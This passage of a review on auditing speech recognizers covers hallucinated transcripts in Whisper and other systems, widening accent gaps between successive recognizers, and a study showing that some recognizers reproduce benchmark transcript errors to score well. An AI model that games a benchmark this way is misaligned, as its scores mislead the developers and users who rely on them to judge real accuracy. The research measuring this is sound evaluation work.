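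| Harmless slips | I took tablets Monday and felt a lot better by the end of the week | 4 | 25% |
| Hallucination | I took the tablets on Monday and felt much better by the end of the week then I stopped them | 4 | 25% |

The first output omits two small words and replaces "much" with "a lot". The second is correct except for a fluent statement added at the end, which could change a doctor's decision. Counting insertions separately doesn't isolate this kind of error, because a recognizer that transcribes a stutter too faithfully also inserts words.

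WER is undefined for recordings without speech, because the reference has no words and the formula divides by zero. Robustness benchmarks built from perturbed speech never include such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech.

In the aphasia audit, Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 hallucinations by hand, all from Whisper. Of these, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. Hallucinations occurred in 1.2% of those speakers' recordings, compared with 0.2% for the other speakers. Long pauses made hallucinations more likely, and aphasia multiplied the odds by about 4.5 even after adjustment for pauses and other factors. The true numbers may be higher, because the team reviewed only some of the transcripts.

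Hallucinations this rare hardly affect average WER. The recordings of people with aphasia average 27 words, so if each of the 53 hallucinations added ten words, the group's WER would rise by less than half a point. Yet an earlier audit, which *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper* also cites, classified about 38% of Whisper's hallucinations as potentially harmful or misleading.

Whisper is not the only recognizer with this problem. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran seven recognizers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They picked the clips on which the seven transcripts disagreed most, and paid annotators to mark text with no basis in the sound. The final collection has 3,611 clips:

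| Recognizer | WER | Clips with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 37.3% | 29.4% |
| CrisperWhisper | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | 42.9% | 33.7% |
| Canary-1b | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 74.2% | 43.8% |
| Canary-1b-Flash | 110.5% | 30.4% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.64. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper large-v2, hallucinated least, although its WER was ten points higher than large-v3's. Canary-1b-Flash had by far the highest WER but a middling hallucination rate, probably because it got stuck repeating phrases more often than the others.

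These rates are far above those in ordinary use because Barański and colleagues deliberately chose difficult clips. The selection may also be unfair to any recognizer that often disagrees with the other six, because the disagreement it creates brings more of its own failures into the collection. The table is therefore better evidence that all seven hallucinate than of which one hallucinates most.

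WER could not reliably separate clips with hallucinations from those without. Some hallucinations occurred at a WER of 6.25%, or one error in sixteen words. Many were short, such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", and for the average recognizer ten phrases made up 55% of all hallucinations. Short phrases can still be harmful, since an invented "yes" could matter a great deal in a recorded agreement. A language model rated more than 38% of the hallucinations from Whisper large-v2 and the two Canary models as severe.

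Poor recordings seem to make hallucination worse. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low hallucination rates for two audio-language models on parliamentary speeches but up to 20% on noisier telephone conversations. The two sets also differ in style of speech, so noise may not be the only cause.

A rare failure can also dominate WER. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. That output would add more than 180 percentage points to a pooled WER over their 284 recordings of severe dysarthria. Invented text can barely change WER or dominate it, depending on its length, so auditors need to count hallucinations separately.

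### Setbacks between systems

WERV and transcript disagreement under repeated noise describe one version of a recognizer, and a replacement may behave quite differently. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025, most of them openly available, on eight sets of accented English. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap in WER ranged from 9 to 26 points and narrowed significantly over the period in only two sets.

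The largest setback affected speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. On one list of short English sentences, their WER was 65 points higher with MMS, a multilingual recognizer that Meta released in 2023, than with the Whisper model that preceded it in the series. The two systems come from different companies and Meta's main aim was to cover more languages, so MMS was not an update to Whisper. Even so, developers could not safely have assumed that the newer recognizer would be at least as good for everyone.

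Metzger and colleagues summarise such setbacks with the mean degradation, which is the average increase in WER over all pairs of systems in which the later one has the higher WER. If four successive systems have WERs of 10%, 8%, 20% and 9%, the increases are 10, 12 and 1 points, and the mean degradation is 7.7 points. On the list with the 65-point loss, the mean degradation was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for mainstream American English. It was higher for the minority accent in all eight sets, and the difference was significant in six.

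Part of this difference follows from the method. Metzger and colleagues chose the accent with the highest average WER, and an accent on which some systems fail badly will show large swings, while one whose WER stays near zero can show only small ones. The measure also ignores how often setbacks occur. In one of the eight sets, a single recording of one of the researchers represents the standard accent, which makes that comparison particularly weak. The setbacks still affect people, however they are averaged.

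Developers may not notice differences in accuracy between accents because they rarely test for them. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English datasets in the technical reports for speech recognizers, and only 12 used data chosen with accent diversity in mind. Providers of commercial services can also change a model without announcing a new version, so Alsayegh and Masood date their results to 17 and 18 September 2025. A customer can detect such changes, even without reference transcripts, by running the same recordings from different groups of speakers at intervals and comparing the new transcripts with the old ones.

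### Benchmark optimisation

Every score that compares a recognizer with its own clean error relies on the clean WER being honest. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested this for 11 open recognizers. The team works at Hume AI, a company that sells voice technology. They define benchmark optimisation as a gain in score that comes from peculiarities of the benchmark instead of better transcription, and they looked for it with three probes:

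- **Reference errors.** Where a benchmark's transcript is wrong, a faithful recognizer should follow the sound. The team measured how often each one reproduced the mistake instead.
- **Silenced numbers.** They erased a spoken number from the audio and checked whether the recognizer still wrote it.
- **Spelling habits.** They checked whether a recognizer switched between spellings that sound the same, such as "Mr" and "Mister", to match the transcripts of each collection.

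For the first probe, Lebryk and colleagues used VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament. They looked for places where four other recognizers all contradicted the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 likely mistakes this way, affecting about 3% of the reference words. Human annotators had independently marked 93% of them.

The six recognizers with the lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the benchmark's transcripts. The other five, with WERs of 6.5% or more, reproduced at most 10%. For example, the transcripts often leave out an opening "thank you, Mr President", and the same six recognizers left it out nearly every time. When the team cut the audio down to that phrase alone, these six transcribed it in 67% to 100% of cases, so they could recognize the words they had omitted on the benchmark.

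The other probes support the same conclusion. The strongest recognizers recovered up to about 40% of the silenced numbers on LibriSpeech, although numbers are hard to guess from context. Six of the 11 recognizers matched the collection's choice of "Mr" or "Mister" more often than expected by chance.

Some recognizers also reproduce reference errors outside the benchmark. On parliamentary recordings from June 2026, too recent for any of the models to have trained on, Microsoft's Phi-4 reproduced 19% of the reference errors, the same share as on VoxPopuli. The rate for Kimi-Audio, one of the apparently faithful recognizers, rose from 3% to 14%. The first probe therefore probably also picks up some general habits, such as dropping polite phrases. The evidence of benchmark-specific behaviour is stronger for Cohere's recognizer, whose rate fell from 30% on VoxPopuli to 12% on the new recordings.

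Noise affected the copying unevenly, which matters for robustness scores. With white noise at 10 dB, the share of mistakes reproduced fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen and from 17% to 4% for Parakeet, but stayed at 29% for Cohere's recognizer. The effect on WER is easy to estimate. If 3% of the reference words are wrong and a recognizer copies a fifth of those mistakes, its WER falls by 0.6 points. Here is an invented recognizer with and without this advantage:

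| | Clean WER | Noisy WER | WERD | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 6.2% | 9.0% | 2.8 points | 1.45 |
| Copying in quiet only | 5.6% | 9.0% | 3.4 points | 1.61 |
| Copying in quiet and in noise | 5.6% | 8.4% | 2.8 points | 1.50 |

Adding noise to a public benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair test. If noise stops the copying, the recognizer looks more fragile than it is, because part of the rise in WER comes from losing an unfair advantage. NWERD and effective robustness are distorted in the same way. If the copying continues in noise, WERD is correct, but the error ratio is still slightly too high and the noisy WER is too low.

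These figures can't be used to correct the rankings in *Speech Robust Bench*, which uses different clean recordings and mostly older recognizers. Whisper large-v3 copied only 2% of the mistakes, but nobody has run the same probes on large-v2, the benchmark's top-ranked English recognizer. New recordings with carefully checked transcripts would avoid most of the problem.

### Causes and untested systems

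Audits based on transcripts can show that a recognizer fails without showing why. Even with access to the models' internals, Lebryk and colleagues could not trace the copying to its origin in training. Removing one learned pattern from the internal signals cut the copying by 82% to 92% in three recognizers but had no effect on Phi-4. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its public training data, but the six recognizers copied no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others, so this overlap does not seem to explain the copying.

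The cause of hallucinations is also unsettled. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) interfered with a late stage of processing in two recognizers so that the sound no longer properly guided the text. The output became garbled or repetitive, but none of the 354 examples they judged was a fluent invention. This loss of guidance may be necessary for a hallucination, but something else must make the text fluent.

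Auditors of commercial services usually can't run such experiments, because they have only the audio they send and the text they get back. Their results also apply only to the systems and dates they tested. Mei and colleagues found no hallucinations in five of the six services they audited in October 2023, and Google has since released two newer generations to replace the model they used. The aphasia audit did not include the three NVIDIA recognizers in which Barański and colleagues found invented text.
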